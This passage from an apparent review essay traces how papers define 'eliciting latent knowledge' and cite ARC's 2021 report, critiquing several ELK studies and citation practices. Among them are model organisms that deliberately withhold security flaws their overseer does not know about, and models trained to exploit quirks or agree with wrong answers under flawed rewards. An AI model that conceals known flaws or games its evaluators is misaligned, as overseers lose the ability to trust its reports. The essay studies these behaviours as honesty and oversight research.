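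The persona flagged 96.6 percent of the answers that exploited a quirk and correctly passed 95.3 percent of those that didn't. Without the adapter, the model never reported exploiting a quirk. An ordinary Llama that had never learned the quirks flagged 46.1 percent when it reviewed the same answers.

The adapter is much like the report's reporter. Its training resembles the baseline the report rejects, because it learned from cases where another AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could tell whether the model had misbehaved. None of those cases involved the invented quirks, so the persona was honest about something its training labels didn't cover. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the persona would do if honesty and the labeler's opinion had conflicted in training.

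Dietz and colleagues cite the report only in passing. They write that the internal representations of truth that Burns and colleagues found in models motivated "methods to elicit this latent knowledge", and they cite the report for those methods. This gets the history backward, because the report came out a year before the paper by Burns and colleagues, which cites it. But Dietz and colleagues may only mean that the finding is a good reason to develop such methods, which is true whichever came first.

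Some researchers now include concealment in the definition of ELK. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as extracting information from a model that is "misaligned and more knowledgeable than its overseer". In the SmartVault example, the predictor only has to be more knowledgeable. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both this paper and one by Friedl and colleagues from four months earlier, which defines ELK without requiring misalignment.

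Finke and colleagues' models are a better test of ELK than the Taboo game. The models search code for security flaws, report those the overseer appears to know about, and withhold the rest. An overseer who tested such a model only on known flaws would find nothing wrong with it. An evaluator has the same difficulty with the human simulator, although these models withhold the truth on purpose.

### What an ideal evaluator would say

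*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes ELK as extracting what a model knows about the world when its outputs give people incomplete information. It explains the direct translator and the human simulator correctly. It then uses the term more broadly and proposes to elicit a model's "latent knowledge of an 'ideal' evaluator".

The method is meant to work even though feedback in training will be flawed. Each training prompt includes a label that describes the evaluator, including the evaluator's flaws. When people later use the model, the label describes a better evaluator than any in training, in the hope that the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

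In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on political answers written from four partisan viewpoints, with a label naming the viewpoint. They then gave it the label "UNBIASED", which it had never seen in training. The model was even-handed on 64.8 percent of pairs of opposing questions, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained on the same answers without labels. The original Llama scored 82.0 percent, so the method undid only part of the damage from the biased training.

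In the other experiment, a Qwen model checked users' answers to one-digit sums, and the reward often favored agreeing with wrong answers. The label gave the evaluator's suggestibility, from 33 to 100 percent. When the researchers set it to 0 percent, the model's accuracy averaged 73.8 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for a model trained without labels. The method worked in six of nine training runs, and in the other three the model kept agreeing with users.

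Knowing how an ideal evaluator would judge an answer is different from knowing what happened. The difference hardly matters for one-digit sums, where an evaluator who isn't suggestible will mark the right answer as right, but it matters a great deal in the SmartVault. If the model treats "ideal" as meaning someone who sees through every possible trick, its answers have to be true. If it treats the word as meaning a very careful human expert, its answers will match what that expert would believe, and the model will still be a human simulator, though of a more careful human.

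The paper mentions a related worry that a model may interpret the label in terms of existing evaluation methods and ignore a purely hypothetical standard. The researchers think a model would take such labels somewhat seriously, but say they are uncertain.

Of the eight papers, this one most clearly extends the meaning of "latent knowledge" after citing the report for it. But the new meaning isn't one of the older ones, since nobody working on LAMA or AutoPrompt was trying to recover a model's idea of a perfect judge.

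### Papers on ELK that don't cite the report

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) has a section called "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". Chereddy writes that the field looks for patterns in a model's activations that "reliably track the truth", even when nobody can trust the output. He cites the 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues for this, and the reference list doesn't include the 2021 report.

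The wording is closer to the abstract by Mallen and colleagues, who write that ELK looks for patterns in activations that "robustly track the true state of the world", especially where the output is untrusted. Chereddy discusses their paper a few sentences later, so the definition may come from it even though Chereddy credits Burns and colleagues.

Chereddy's experiment somewhat resembles the SmartVault. A video classifier gets two clips of bowling, one in which the ball hits the pins and one in which it rolls into the gutter. The classifier labels both clips "bowling", but its activations differ, and the difference grows steadily from the middle layers to the last. Chereddy concludes that the model represents the outcome of the throw even though its label doesn't indicate it.

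Chereddy acknowledges that, with only two clips, the difference could also come from the background or any other difference between them. A probe could tell the clips apart perfectly from the first layer, which Chereddy attributes to superficial differences. Anyone who watches the clips can see whether the pins fall, so the outcome is latent only in the sense that the model doesn't output it.

The other paper, *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), makes more serious mistakes. It states that Mallen and colleagues "formally introduced" ELK in 2023 and proposed CCS, but Christiano and colleagues had named ELK in 2021, and Burns and colleagues had proposed CCS in 2022. *MechELK* includes neither work in its references, although Mallen and colleagues include both in theirs. EleutherAI, the research group that hosts the paper by Mallen and colleagues on its website, says there that Christiano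 and his organization "identified the ELK problem in a report".

At least two other references in *MechELK* lead to the wrong paper. *MechELK* cites "Zou et al., 2023" for representation engineering, a way of steering a model by adjusting its activations, but the entry in the reference list is a different 2023 paper by Zou and others, about attacks that make models ignore their safety training. It also cites "Lanham et al., 2023" for activation steering, but that paper is a study of whether models' written reasoning is faithful.

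*MechELK* uses "latent knowledge" for knowledge that a model's outputs fail to reflect, and defines it formally. Let $h_y^{(\ell)}$ be the activations in layer $\ell$ after the model has read a question followed by the answer $y$, and let $y^*$ be the right answer. The model has latent knowledge of $y^*$ if it outputs something else, but there is some layer $\ell$ and some linear function $\phi$ with

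$$\phi\big(h_{y^*}^{(\ell)}\big)>\phi\big(h_y^{(\ell)}\big)\quad\text{for every wrong answer } y.$$

This condition is far too easy to meet. The paper's example has four possible answers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Four such lists will almost always be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. For each of the four, there is then a linear function that gives 1 for that list and 0 for the other three. The definition allows a different function for each question, so a model would count as having latent knowledge of the right answer to practically every question it gets wrong, and also of each wrong answer.

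The method has a similar problem, because the published algorithm takes the right answer as an input. It picks out features of the activations that distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones, keeps those that make the right answer more probable, and amplifies them. The model will then often give the right answer, whether or not it knew it before. Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7 percent, but the point of ELK is to find out things people don't already know, and a method that needs the right answer as an input can't do that.

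### What papers on prompting and fine-tuning cite instead

Papers on prompting have good sources of their own for the idea that models contain knowledge a prompt can bring out. *Persona Knowledge-Aligned Prompt Tuning Method for Online Debate* (2024) has a section on "knowledge elicitation". It cites three papers from 2019 and 2020 for the claim that language models store substantial knowledge, which people can access by having the models generate text. The three include LAMA and the prompt search by Jiang and colleagues, which both support the claim.

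*Chain-of-Layer* (2024), which prompts models to arrange concepts into a hierarchy, likewise credits LAMA and two other tests with laying the groundwork for extracting stored knowledge. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) uses the phrase "prompting a model to elicit information" and warns that a model outputs only what it treats as relevant to the prompt. It says later methods raise the lower bound that LAMA gives.

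Fine-tuning papers are less consistent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* argues that fine-tuning only needs to elicit concepts that a model already has, such as mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness. It cites the 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues for this. That paper is reasonable evidence for truthfulness, but none of its ten datasets tests mathematics or helpfulness.

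Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, who taught a model the identifiers of medical terms, credit Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-Out* for the term "latent knowledge", but *Inside-Out* uses the term "hidden knowledge" in its abstract and definitions. The concepts also differ. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi look for latent knowledge by sampling from the model's output probabilities, so what they find is at least partly visible from outside the model and isn't evidence of hidden knowledge as *Inside-Out* defines it.

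*Inside-Out*, in turn, cites the 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues as one of two that hinted at hidden knowledge, and that paper cites the 2021 report. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi don't cite the report themselves, and have no reason to, but a reader can get from their paper to the report by following three citations.

The evidence therefore suggests that "latent knowledge" changes meaning from paper to paper, and that some papers about ELK don't cite the report that named it. It doesn't support the broader suspicion that papers on prompting and fine-tuning cite the report for ideas it didn't introduce.

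### How the mistakes could have happened

Researchers have measured how often citations go wrong in other fields. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury studied misprints in about 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper. They found 196 citations with misprints but only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. So many people are very unlikely to have made the same error independently, so most of them must have copied the reference from somebody else. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about 20 percent of people who cite a paper have read it. The true share may be higher, since people can copy a reference and still read the paper.

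Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies that compared citations with their sources. About 25 percent of the citations misrepresented the source in some way, and about 12 percent did so seriously. Given these rates, it would not be surprising if a paper had cited the 2021 report for an idea about prompting.

Copying doesn't explain the mistakes in the papers on ELK very well. If Park and colleagues had copied the entries for ELK and CCS from Mallen and colleagues' reference list, they would have had the right sources for both.

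A search by title better explains *MechELK*. Anyone who searches for "eliciting latent knowledge" is likely to find the paper by Mallen and colleagues, a regular research paper whose title begins with those words. Someone in a hurry could take it for the origin of the problem. The same kind of search could lead an author who writes about prompts to the 2021 report, but for the prompting papers above it evidently led to LAMA instead.

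Chereddy's definition looks more like a case of citing Burns and colleagues instead of the report. Their 2022 paper has "latent knowledge" in its title and a method that others can run, so it's natural to cite it for the whole subject. This habit leaves the report out of reference lists, but it wouldn't by itself cause anyone to cite the report for the wrong thing.

A language model may have written some references. A program asked to fill in "Zou et al., 2023" could easily insert the wrong 2023 paper by Zou, but so could a person picking from a long file of saved references, and the entry doesn't show which happened. Knowing that authors used AI doesn't help much either. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi disclose that they used GPT-5.1 to polish their language. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* discloses that AI assistants helped with drafting, yet its description of the two reporters is among the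 most accurate in the sample.

### Counting citations of a Google Doc

The report is a Google Doc, with no journal, volume or page numbers, and no publisher to fix its title and date. People share it by link, as in an announcement on an Oregon State University mailing list for a meeting to discuss it. The Alignment Research Center announced it in a forum post with a different title, *ARC's first technical report: Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, and a page that catalogs the post lists the three authors in a different order.

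Authors who cite the report have to write their own bibliography entry for it, and the entries vary. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, lists a different work that is easy to confuse with the report, a Medium post by Christiano alone (last row of the table).

| Listed in | Title | Year | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | "Eliciting latent knowledge" | 2022 | Google Doc |
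| Mallen and colleagues | Full title with subtitle | 2021 | Alignment Research Center |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Full title with subtitle | 2021 | Shortened link |
| *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* | Full title with subtitle | 2021 | Forum page |
| *Expert Survey* | "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" | 2023 | Medium |

Searching the citations in this table for the subtitle, "How to tell if your eyes deceive you", finds three of the four entries for the report. It misses the one by Burns and colleagues, whose paper did the most to spread the phrase. Searching for the short title finds all four, but it also finds the Medium post and would bring up every reference to the paper by Mallen and colleagues. Accepting only entries dated 2021 removes the Medium post, but it also removes the entry by Burns and colleagues.

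Automatic matching of entries in a database involves the same choices. Requiring the same title and year may split the report into two works with fewer citations each. Looser matching may add the Medium post's citations to the report's.

Papers with a regular publisher have this problem too, though it is usually easier to fix. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, seems to list AutoPrompt twice. One entry has the published title, and the other omits the name "AutoPrompt" and has "using automatically generated prompts" instead of "with automatically generated prompts". Anyone who notices can check the published version and merge the two. Merging entries would not add Chereddy's paper or *MechELK* to the 2021 report's citation count, because neither lists the report as a reference.
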